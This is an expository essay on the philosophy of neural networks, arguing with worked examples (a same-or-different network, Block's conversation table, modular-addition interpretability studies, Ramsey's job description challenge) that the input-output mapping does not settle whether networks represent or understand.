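# Whether neural networks are only causal input-output mappings, and whether that settles if they represent or understand

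## The claim that a neural network only maps inputs to outputs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many adjustable connections. Such networks translate languages, recognise faces and write prose, and people describe them in mental terms, saying that a network "knows" a fact, "represents" a face or "understands" a question. Some philosophers and engineers object to these words. They argue that a network turns stimuli into responses through a chain of physical causes, and that no link in that chain means anything. Others accept the description but reject the conclusion, since a brain also turns stimuli into responses through physical causes. The disagreement often depends on a word such as "only" or "mere". Cohn-Gordon notes in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* that people discussing AI often use the phrase "mere pattern recognition" to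 draw a supposed contrast between true understanding and a shallow trick.

### How a trained network works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network as a set of connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, with hidden units between the input units and the output units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activation of the next. A receiving unit multiplies each sender's activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero.

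Take a network that compares two items, a and b, each either 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- h2 = b − a, or 0 if that is negative
- y = h1 + h2

The weights from a and b into h1 are 1 and −1, those into h2 are −1 and 1, and both weights into the output are 1. When a = 1 and b = 0, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1, which means "unlike". When a and b are both 1, h1 and h2 are both 0, so the output is 0, which means "alike".

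Every neural network has the general form y = f(x; w), where x is the input, y is the output, w is the list of all the weights, and f is the function determined by the layout of the units. In a large language model, x is text encoded as numbers, and y is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The input-output mapping pairs every possible input with an output, or with probabilities of outputs. Some networks also feed earlier hidden activity back in, so their relevant input is the whole sequence so far.

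A training program sets the weights of a large network. It starts with random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the trainers want. For a language model, the desired output is the next piece of the text itself. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that in the comparing network the weight from h1 to the output is 0.6 instead of 1. The input (1, 0) then gives 0.6 where the right answer is 1, so the squared error is 0.16. At that point, the squared error falls at a rate of 0.8 per unit of increase in the weight. Increasing the weight by one tenth of that rate brings both the weight and the output to 0.68, and the squared error to about 0.10. Backpropagation calculates this rate for every weight, working backwards layer by layer from the output. After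 many rounds, the network may also give good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

A neural network's computation is causal in the sense that the physical state of the chips at one step produces their state at the next, until an output appears. A causal description lists which states bring about which others, without reference to meaning. A network can be causal in this sense without having learned anything about causes. In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) complain that networks cannot tell correlation from causation. A network may detect a link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, but it cannot tell what kind of link it is unless the training data state this explicitly. Whether or not they are right, their complaint is about what a network can extract from its data, and a network that had extracted only correlations would still produce its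 outputs through an entirely causal process.

### Representation, and four questions about it

Hardly anyone objects to saying that a car's fuel gauge represents how much fuel is in the tank. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. Its content is what it indicates, such as that the tank is half full. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle can point to half when the tank is empty, and the gauge then misrepresents the fuel level. The driver also uses the needle's position to decide whether to stop for petrol. Similarly, a representation in the sense that matters for networks is an inner state that stands for something, can misrepresent it, and plays its part in the system because of what it stands for.

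In a network, the candidate vehicles are the hidden states, the patterns of activity between input and output. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, gives the usual description of hidden layers, which "learn to represent features and perform computations that map inputs to outputs". This description of the mapping already includes the word "represent", which critics think is unjustified. They also have a point about the gauge. Engineers designed it and drivers read it, so one may think that its content comes from them. Nobody reads h1 while the network runs. If h1 = 1 has a content, such as "the first item is 1 and the second is not", something else has to supply it.

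People who argue about whether networks have minds tend to run four questions together:

1. Do any inner states of the network represent anything at all?
2. If some do, what exactly do they represent?
3. Does the system as a whole understand anything?
4. Is it conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that system?

A car's fuel gauge shows that whether something represents is a separate question from what it represents and from whether it understands or feels. The gauge represents something, yet one can still ask whether the needle stands for the volume of fuel, the height of the float or the current in a wire. No one credits the car with understanding or feelings. Similarly, a finding that a network's hidden state represents the colour of a traffic light would not show that the network experiences red, and a proof that networks feel nothing would not show that their states represent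 nothing. Whether understanding requires consciousness is disputed, so it is better not to assume an answer at the start.

### The argument in premises

Put in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. A trained network is a causal mapping from stimuli to responses.
2. Nothing in a causal mapping from stimuli to responses has meaning.
3. So a trained network neither represents anything nor understands anything.

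The "is" in premise 1 can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, the premise gives one true description of the network among others, which almost nobody would deny. But premise 2 then has to cover everything that causally turns stimuli into responses, including human brains, so anyone who holds it must either deny meaning to brains as well or say what brains add. On the strong reading, premise 1 says that a network is a mapping and has no other features that could bear on meaning. This makes premise 2 easier to accept, but premise 1 now needs support beyond the fact that the mapping exists. An argument does not establish its conclusion if premise 1 is defended on the weak reading and the conclusion depends on the strong one.

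Millière recounts that researchers traditionally assumed a narrower version of premise 1, on which a network learns many specific pairings and each layer processes an input in a way tied to that input's particular content. He cites work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea on networks that don't fit this description, including some that retrieve stored memories and compare each with the present situation using the same calculation, whatever the memories concern. This counts against the view that a network is just a collection of separate associations. It does not count against premise 1 in its general form, because a procedure that applies to all inputs alike is still a causal mapping.

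The first step is to test the strong reading of premise 1 by asking what an account of inputs and outputs leaves out about the inside of the network. Testing premise 2 requires a standard for when a link in a causal chain is also a representation, evidence from experiments in which researchers read and alter hidden states, and attention to what such experiments cannot decide. Even if hidden states meet that standard, a defender of premise 2 can argue that causes never settle what a state is about, so we also need to examine that argument and what else might settle it, such as the history of training. The conclusion's claim about understanding needs a separate test, since a system could have representations and still understand nothing.

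### The claim as a criticism of networks

Landgrebe, an AI developer, and Smith, a philosopher, wrote in 2019 about the translation systems of the day. They say a developer gives a network only pairs of inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence with its German translation or an email with the label "spam", and training fits "a very large polynomial" to them. They call such models "agnostic" because the models start with no prior knowledge of the task or the world. They use "meaning" for the relevance to thought and action that humans attribute to what they sense. They argue that humans attribute it immediately because evolution equipped them to, and that infants sort the world into solid objects before they learn grammar. A network without that equipment, in their view, relies on surface regularities, such as green grass behind cows and grey asphalt behind cars.

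Landgrebe and Smith give good examples from machine translation. In January 2019 Google Translate turned a German sentence about ordering a soldier named Mehl to run into "We have ordered flour to run", because *Mehl* is also the German word for flour and the training text had mostly paired those two words. In a test they borrow from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, "his car and her car" became *sa voiture et sa voiture* in French, which loses the difference between the owners. They also ask what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", and in the same sentence with "quick" instead of "slow". Readers work this out from what they know about chases. For the general quality of machine translation, they cite the Transformer, the 2017 Google design that today's language models are based on. It scored 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French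 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Landgrebe and Smith would expect an average bilingual speaker to score 75 to 85.

One of their technical reasons is the mistaken claim that the Transformer packs each sentence into a single vector of 1024 numbers and so loses the relations between its words. The Transformer gives each word piece its own vector, and its layers combine these vectors, so the relations within a sentence remain available. Their complaint about context beyond the sentence was fairer, because the system was trained on separate sentence pairs.

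This account of performance is now out of date. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard tests are close to saturation and that some researchers claim "layman human parity" for languages with plentiful text. It also warns that overlap measures such as BLEU become misleading as translations improve. The organisers of a yearly competition had already evaluated 60 systems on texts they selected for difficulty, as reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). In Tencent's technical report *Hy-MT3* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all score around 95 out of 100 for translation between English and some thirty other languages, though the judges were AI models. But the same report found that Tencent's own previous model made at least one accuracy error in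 56% of 5,000 real-world texts.

Machine translation systems also still make errors of the kind Hofstadter described. Given "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a feminine Czech noun for the nurses, although the men's record implies that they are men. Zouhar and colleagues accept an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations fail on it, so their 3,456 inputs in 109 languages show the limits of these systems but give little indication of how they perform in ordinary use.

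Neither the old blunders nor the new scores test premise 2, because if a causal mapping has no meaning in it, a flawless translation program has no more meaning in it than a bad one. John Searle drew this lesson from his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese purely by following rules. Landgrebe and Smith do not seem to hold premise 2 in that general form. They propose joining networks to logical definitions that experts write by hand, and they credit one such program, which checks some 70,000 car-glass repair bills a year, with "semantic fidelity". Yet that program also turns inputs into outputs by physical causes. Their real target is a mapping learned from example pairs alone, without prior knowledge, and they need to explain why knowledge that experts write in can carry meaning while knowledge acquired in training cannot. They remain pessimistic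 about AI in general, and in a later book they hold that AI systems more powerful than humans are impossible.

### The claim as a behaviourist programme

Behaviourists can gladly accept premise 1 and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Behaviourism is the school of psychology that explains what animals and people do by stimuli, responses and consequences. Its central principle, the law of effect, is that behaviour with good consequences becomes more frequent and behaviour with bad ones less so. B. F. Skinner's radical behaviourism also covered what goes on inside the skin, and counted thoughts as covert behaviour subject to the same laws as visible behaviour.

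Behaviourist terms apply easily to networks. The prompt is the stimulus, the output is overt behaviour, the activity of the hidden layers is covert behaviour, and training corresponds to the law of effect. On this reading, intelligence is behaviour that fits its environment well, and talk of minds adds nothing to the explanation for networks or humans, so calling a network "only a mapping from stimuli to responses" is not a criticism. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, gives the reason for distrusting mental vocabulary. He defines mentalism as the habit of tracing behaviour to causes in some dimension outside behaviour, and he lists representations among these supposed causes.

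Both enthusiasts and critics of neural networks link them to behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind using neural networks, among the movements that followed or revived behaviourism. In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat likens the layers of a language model to internal stimulus-response connections, as part of an argument that such models are not models of intelligence. Since both sides use this description, their disagreement is probably about something else.

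The behaviourist reading also has weaknesses. In the training described above, the training program uses the right answer to compute a separate correction for each weight, whereas a rat in a maze gets only food or no food and has to find the right turn by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat's situation, because the network receives only a score for what it did. It is also unclear whether Moore's objection applies to hidden states, which are numbers in a chip that anyone with access can record and change. Saying that such a state represents something adds a further description of a physical cause, and one can ask whether that description helps predict what the network will do.

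Many different inner arrangements could produce the same behaviour. A behaviourist would say that the particular arrangement therefore explains little, and that the history of training explains why the behaviour exists. But the same fact means that the input-output mapping doesn't fully describe a network, since two networks can share the same mapping and still differ inside.

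## What the mapping description leaves out

### When the description is true

A trained network always gives the same output for the same input only if its weights have stopped changing and nothing carries over from one use to the next. Feedforward networks, in which activity runs one way from input to output, meet both conditions once training ends. For example, the comparing network above gives 1 for the input (1, 0) regardless of which inputs it processed before.

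Recurrent networks feed earlier hidden activity back in, so only the whole sequence of inputs determines their output. Take a single unit that starts at 0 and adds each new number to its last value. After the sequence 2, 3 its value is 5, and after 1, 3 it is 4, although the latest input is 3 both times. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that one can "unravel" a looping system through time. Each unit at each step then counts as a separate variable, and the loop becomes a longer one-way chain.

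A language model runs repeatedly on its own output, so it has one mapping for a single step and another for the whole run. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "yes". The reply "yes." then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A mapping from prompts to final answers leaves out any text the model produced before the answer, which in many current systems includes long stretches of working.

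The word "mapping" is ambiguous. In mathematics, a mapping is a set of pairs, such as the set that pairs any two whole numbers with their sum, and it causes nothing. People also use "mapping" for the physical process by which a machine goes through the steps from an input to an output. That process has effects, and it involves more than which output goes with which input. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that a trained network is a causal mapping, mixes these two senses. Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction. They do not count recursive functions, which define mathematically which outputs belong to which inputs, as computational models, because they think a computational model must have a causal interpretation.

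The physical causes in an artificial network are events in computer chips. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, points out that researchers typically write networks in ordinary programming languages and run them on ordinary computers. A hidden unit is then a number that the chip computes, stores in memory cells and uses in the next calculation, rather than a separate physical part like a neuron in a brain. The same circuits may compute one unit's value and then another's. The number still has a causal role, because different voltages in the cells that store it could lead to a different output.

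### The parity reply

A brain also fits the description of a causal input-output mapping, provided that the mapping allows for memory. The same stimulus can produce different responses on different days because people remember things, so the input has to include the brain's initial state and everything that has acted on it since. The output is a response, or probabilities of responses if some neural activity is genuinely random. According to the parity reply, a description that also fits brains cannot by itself show that networks lack representations, unless brains lack them too.

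In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that a mapping of this kind could describe human behaviour, however rich or continuous that behaviour seems. He imagines a surface covering all your sense organs that rounds off every stimulus, turning 0.111… into 0.11. If the rounding is fine enough, it makes no difference to what you think or do, but only finitely many sequences of stimuli can then reach you in a finite time. In principle, someone could list them all with a response beside each. Block also gives a version that doesn't depend on human physiology. If Martians were like us in every other way but their eyes passed on pictures made of black and white dots, as in a newspaper, nobody would deny that they were intelligent.

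Some people who doubt that machines can have minds still accept the causal description of brains. Grover Maxwell agreed with the central points of Searle's 1980 article *Minds, brains, and programs*, the source of the Chinese Room. In a commentary published with it, he wrote that the brain is "just a certain causal network of events" and that some of these events are mental, such as thoughts and pains. So Maxwell used "just" to rule out extra ingredients, such as a soul, while still holding that brains have minds.

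The opposite inference is much older than computers. Another commentary quotes Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, who in 1636 denied that animals know anything about the sounds they hear. His reason was that their actions follow from what strikes their senses "as the wheels of a clock necessarily follow the weight or spring". Mersenne does allow that animals have a "representation" of the sound, and denies only that they know what it is. Few people today would accept his argument about dogs, and it is hard to see why it should be any better for networks.

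Brains differ from neural networks in several ways, any of which might matter for meaning. A brain changes its connections throughout life, while the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed. A brain is also made of living cells and has a body to keep alive. But someone who appeals to these differences is no longer arguing from the mapping, and needs a new argument that explains what the difference contributes. Searle makes this kind of argument when he says that the operation of a brain is enough to cause meaning and running a program is not.

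The parity reply defends networks against an objection, but it doesn't show that they represent or understand anything. A stomach also turns inputs into outputs through a chain of causes, and nobody infers from this that it represents its contents. A behaviourist can accept the reply and still explain both brains and networks without representations. Making progress on whether networks represent or understand requires looking at what happens between input and output.

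### One mapping and three insides

Psychologists have long tested whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations. They show two pairs of items and ask whether the relation within each pair is the same. It is the same for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the items in each pair match. It is also the same for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because the items in each pair differ. According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while other primates and pigeons have not. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees succeed only if experimenters give them symbols to help.

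Geiger and colleagues build a small network for the task by hand, simplifying a larger one from *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that has eight inputs and twenty-four hidden units. The small network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1 in the case we need. The first pair is x1 and x2, and the second pair is x3 and x4. Write ReLU(z) for z, or 0 if z is negative. The first hidden layer contains the comparing network's two hidden units twice over, once for each pair:

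- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The sum h1 + h2 equals |x1 − x2|, the size of the difference within the first pair. From here on, call this sum a, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair, h3 + h4, b. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a is 0 if the first pair is alike and 1 if it is unlike, and the same goes for b and the second pair. The second hidden layer then compares the two results:

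- k1 = ReLU(a − b) and k2 = ReLU(b − a)
- k3 = a and k4 = b

The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). If y is 0, the answer is "same relation", and if y is greater than 0, it is "different". There are sixteen possible inputs, four for each combination of a and b. One example of each shows the arithmetic:

| x1 x2 x3 x4 | h1 h2 h3 h4 | a, b | k1 k2 k3 k4 | Sum before ReLU | y | Answer |
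|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1, 1 | 0 0 1 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |
| 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1, 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0, 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |

The minus signs are essential. With +0.99 in both places, two unlike pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "different".

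A lookup table with sixteen rows gives the same answers. Its first four rows pair 0000 with "same", 0001 with "different", 0010 with "different" and 0011 with "same". A machine that uses the table finds the row that matches the input and prints the answer in that row. This machine also has internal causes, but apart from the input and the selected row, none of its states depends on whether the first pair is alike.

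Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit for the task. One of its inner states records whether the first pair is alike, but nothing later in the circuit uses that state. Another state depends directly on all four inputs, and the output copies it. Geiger and colleagues leave open how the circuit gets from four inputs to one answer in a single step. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, one simple way is to count the ones and answer "same" if the number is even and "different" if it is odd. This gives the right answer for all sixteen possible inputs. For example, 1001 contains two ones, so the answer is "same", while 1011 contains three, so the answer is "different".

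The network compares pairs, the table finds a row and the second circuit counts ones, but all three have the same mapping on these sixteen inputs. Someone who knew only the mapping could not tell which system they had, or even whether it used pairs at all, because "both pairs show the same relation" and "the number of ones is even" describe the same eight inputs. One way to tell the systems apart is to change an inner state directly and see whether the answer changes. Changing the state for the first pair can change the network's answer but never changes the second circuit's.

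New inputs can also distinguish them. If the items can be any whole numbers, one new input is 0, 1, 0, 2. The numbers differ within both pairs, so the right answer is "same". In the network, a is 1 and b is 2, so the sum before the last ReLU is 1 − 2.97. This is negative, so y is 0, which means "same". If the second circuit adds up its inputs and checks whether the total is even, it gets 3 and answers "different". The table has no row for this input. The network also fails when the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. For 0, 1, 0, 200, it gives 0.01, which means "different".

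A defender of the strong reading of premise 1 could reply that we just hadn't written down enough of the mapping, since the mappings do differ once the larger numbers are included. But for any finite list of inputs, somebody can write a longer table that matches the network on all of them, so the problem returns. In practice, people also never have the complete mapping. Geiger and colleagues make this point about a child who has passed the test with shapes and faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, we should expect the child to manage a new version with arrows pointing up and down. We have to guess at the child's method to make that prediction, because the answers so far fit many methods.

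The strong reading is therefore false if it claims that a network is only its input-output mapping. The network's internal workings may still be irrelevant to meaning, but showing that requires an argument about those workings.

### A machine that converses from a list

The sixteen-row table is too simple to seem intelligent. In the same 1981 paper, Block described a table for conversation. He was arguing against the definition that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He had already strengthened his opponents' definition to avoid standard objections, such as that a paralysed person can be intelligent but unable to respond.

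To build Block's machine, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second person's replies make sense. They may base the second person on someone in particular, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues until the hour is over.

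The list would be absurdly long, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^4000 strings of 1,000 words. Most of these are gibberish, but the number of sensible conversations is still enormous. Block discusses an estimate that starts from 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and allows a hundred of them in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He suggests ways to shorten the list, such as restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but even this vocabulary allows about 10^2929 strings of 1,000 words.

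Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun as a reply in exactly that conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games are no evidence of his own skill. The machine meets the definition without being intelligent, and Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses, though he does not say that it must produce them as humans do. He gives a later version of the argument in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where he answers the charge of chauvinism by saying that the machine's way of processing information is unintelligent in itself, not merely unlike ours.

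The argument doesn't require that anyone could build the machine. If intelligence meant responding sensibly, an unintelligent machine that responds sensibly would be a contradiction, so one coherent description of such a machine is enough to refute the definition. Block also considers a revised definition, which requires the system to respond sensibly without a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. He replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

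McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks the argument relies too much on imagining clever programmers writing out the replies. If cognitive science one day produced a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table with the same replies and the same pauses, such as the one Aunt Bertha would need to divide 40803 by 203. Nobody would have written those replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an "optimized" version of the first program, and that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original.

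We can make the sixteen-row table by running the same-or-different network on all its inputs and storing the answers, so a table doesn't have to come from a programmer's cleverness. But this conversion removes the states a and b, because the machine that reads the table never works out whether the first pair is alike. If having a certain mental state means having an inner state that does a certain job, the conversion may remove that mental state without changing any answer. McDermott's conclusion seems to depend on assuming that mental states survive any change that preserves the answers, which is close to what Block denies.

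Block's claim that a machine that looks up its replies in a list has the intelligence of a toaster rests on intuition, and it won't persuade people who don't share that intuition. His example also supports a weaker point that doesn't depend on intuition, which is that even if a machine would reply sensibly to any possible remarks for an hour, this wouldn't settle whether its replies come from a list.

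A language model as a whole cannot be Block's machine, because it is much too small. Even a network with a trillion (10^12) weights has no room for 10^1500 conversations. It may have stored some passages word for word, but for most conversations it has to compute the next word from parts that it also uses in other conversations. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek wanted to add to the Turing test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, and hence compress its information about the world. A size limit rules out a complete list of conversations, but it does not determine which of the many possible compressed methods a system uses.

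### Marr's levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of how such descriptions fit together. He distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

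Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, and addition is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the customer puts down the goods. One level below, the register might encode prices in decimal digits and add them column by column with carrying, or use binary digits. At the hardware level it might have notched metal wheels or electronic circuits. An electronic register and a mechanical one can share an algorithm, and two electronic registers can use different ones.

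The mapping description belongs to Marr's computational level, but it gives only half of what he wanted there, because it omits why this mapping is the right one. The network, the sixteen-row table and the second circuit differ at the middle level, which Marr called "representation and algorithm". The list of voltages in a chip belongs to the lowest level. A sceptic who says that a network is "just a mapping" and also "just electricity" describes the top and bottom levels truly but omits the middle one. Marr's scheme doesn't refute the sceptic, though, because the sceptic disputes whether the states at the middle level are representations.

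The scheme is also too coarse for practice. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of methods for training networks. Adam is one such method, with its own rule for the size of each step, and any program that uses Adam must also set an initial learning rate. So one can always describe an algorithm in more detail before reaching the hardware, and whether two systems use the same algorithm may depend on how detailed the description is.

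### Networks that learned to add on a clock

The examples so far were built by hand, but researchers have found similar differences in trained networks. The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, in which the numbers start again after the last one, as on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and on a 113-hour clock, 100 + 50 is 37.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon gave the right answers for the training pairs but failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had stored its examples like a lookup table. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too. Machine-learning researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

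When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found a method from trigonometry. It turns each number into a position on a circle, given by a cosine and a sine, and then combines the positions by the identities

- cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v
- sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

On the ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, where the 2 is. Going past twelve needs no special treatment, because the two angles add up to 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°.

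The network in effect scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a clock with 113 hours its neighbours score 0.998. Because these scores are so close, the network uses several circles, each going round at a different speed. When it adds up the scores from all the circles, the right answer has a clearly higher total than the others.

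Nanda and colleagues also found that the trigonometric method was already developing during a long stretch of training in which the network's errors barely changed, on either the training pairs or new ones. For much of this time, someone who watched only the outputs would have thought that nothing was happening. The memorised answers faded only afterwards, and the errors on the new pairs then fell. Geiger and colleagues cite this work as suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when methods replace memorised answers.

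Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that not all networks add this way. They called Nanda's method the "clock" and described another, the "pizza". A pizza network adds the two positions as arrows instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the arrows are (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5), and their sum is (−0.866, −0.5). This sum points to 210°, which is half of 420°, so doubling it gives 60° again. But the length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 3, which lie opposite each other, the arrows cancel, leaving no direction, so the network has to use its other circles. Zhong and colleagues found the two methods in networks with different designs for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. This looked like a clear case of trained networks computing the same mapping by two methods.

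In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that add modulo 59, including a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had made public. They plotted the joint activity of all the units that work with the same circle, rather than the activity of single units, for every pair of inputs. In both networks the points formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The activity in both also depended on the distance between the two input numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as the distinguishing feature of the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

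An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), described a method the networks share at a more abstract level. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders pick out one number. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Because the modulus, 59, is prime, the networks can only approximate this. In one pizza network, a group of units that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Other groups respond at other spacings, and together the groups narrow the answer down to one number.

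These results weaken the best-known example of two methods behind one mapping, but they do not show that the mapping determines how a network works internally. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The activity in these networks formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and needed four dimensions instead of two. The researchers still count this as the same general method because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, but at a finer level of detail it could count as a second method. Researchers have no settled standard for when two networks work in the same way. A common test is whether a simpler causal model fits both, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this test gives only a yes or a no, so it handles partly fitting explanations poorly.

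If trained networks tend to develop similar internal structures, as these researchers suspect, an observer could sometimes make a good guess about a network's internal structure from its task. But the guess would rely on what is known about training, not on the mapping alone, since a table of 59 × 59 answers would have the same mapping.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues described a more striking difference between small networks that draw a picture by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, including a skull and a butterfly. The trained networks produced nearly identical pictures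 but had a different internal structure. In the bred skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without altering the rest of the skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have this disorganised structure and that it limits how well they generalise. This remains a conjecture, because a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model.

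## When an inner state is a representation and not just a link in a causal chain

In the same-or-different network, the sum a is 0 when the first pair of items matches and 1 when it doesn't, and the network uses a to compute its answer. It seems natural to say that a represents whether the first pair matches, but its causal role isn't enough to show this. Every machine has inner parts that respond to one thing and act on another, and nobody says that a doorbell's wiring represents the visitor's finger. Anyone who thinks that some hidden states are representations needs a standard that those states meet and the wiring doesn't.

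### Ramsey's challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey has argued since 1997 that most talk of representation in neural networks rests on no such standard. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he recalls asking as a graduate student in the 1980s how a network's units were supposed to work as representations. People often shrugged and answered, "what else could they be doing?"

The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, sets out what Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain what the state does in the system that makes it one. Ramsey compares this to a biologist who claims that a structure in the body is a pump. If the biologist can only add that it absorbs a certain chemical, they have described a sponge. Similarly, someone who calls a hidden unit a representation of edges has to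 say more than that it responds to edges and passes activity on, because a relay does that too.

Ramsey rejects what he calls the "receptor notion", the view that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, reports Ramsey's best-known counterexample, the firing pin of a gun. The trigger regularly and reliably causes the pin to move, so the pin would represent the state of the trigger. Akagi also reports that, by the same reasoning, rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. A gunsmith can fully explain how the trigger releases the pin and the pin sets off the cartridge, and the claim that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing. Ramsey thinks the same is true of most hidden states. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes his 2017 complaint that the representational theory of mind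 is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

The challenge of explaining what makes a state a representation is separate from the question of what the state is about. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because a walker uses it to choose a direction. Ramsey points out that someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone steers by the needle. A brain or a chip has no walker inside it, so the challenge is to describe in purely physical terms how a state is used, and still recognise that it is used as a representation.

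Ramsey accepts two kinds of inner representation. One occurs when a machine solves a problem by solving smaller problems inside itself. Suppose a calculator multiplies 3 by 4 by adding 4 three times. We can explain why this gives the product only if we take the states that enter and leave the inner adder to stand for numbers. The other kind occurs when a system contains a model of something and uses parts of the model in place of the real thing. Ramsey illustrates this with imaginary cars that have to follow an S-shaped track. In one car, the track wall pushes in a rod, which turns the steering wheel the other way. In another, a rudder moves along a groove shaped like the track, and the front wheels turn with it. Ramsey counts the groove as a kind of map but the rod as a relay.

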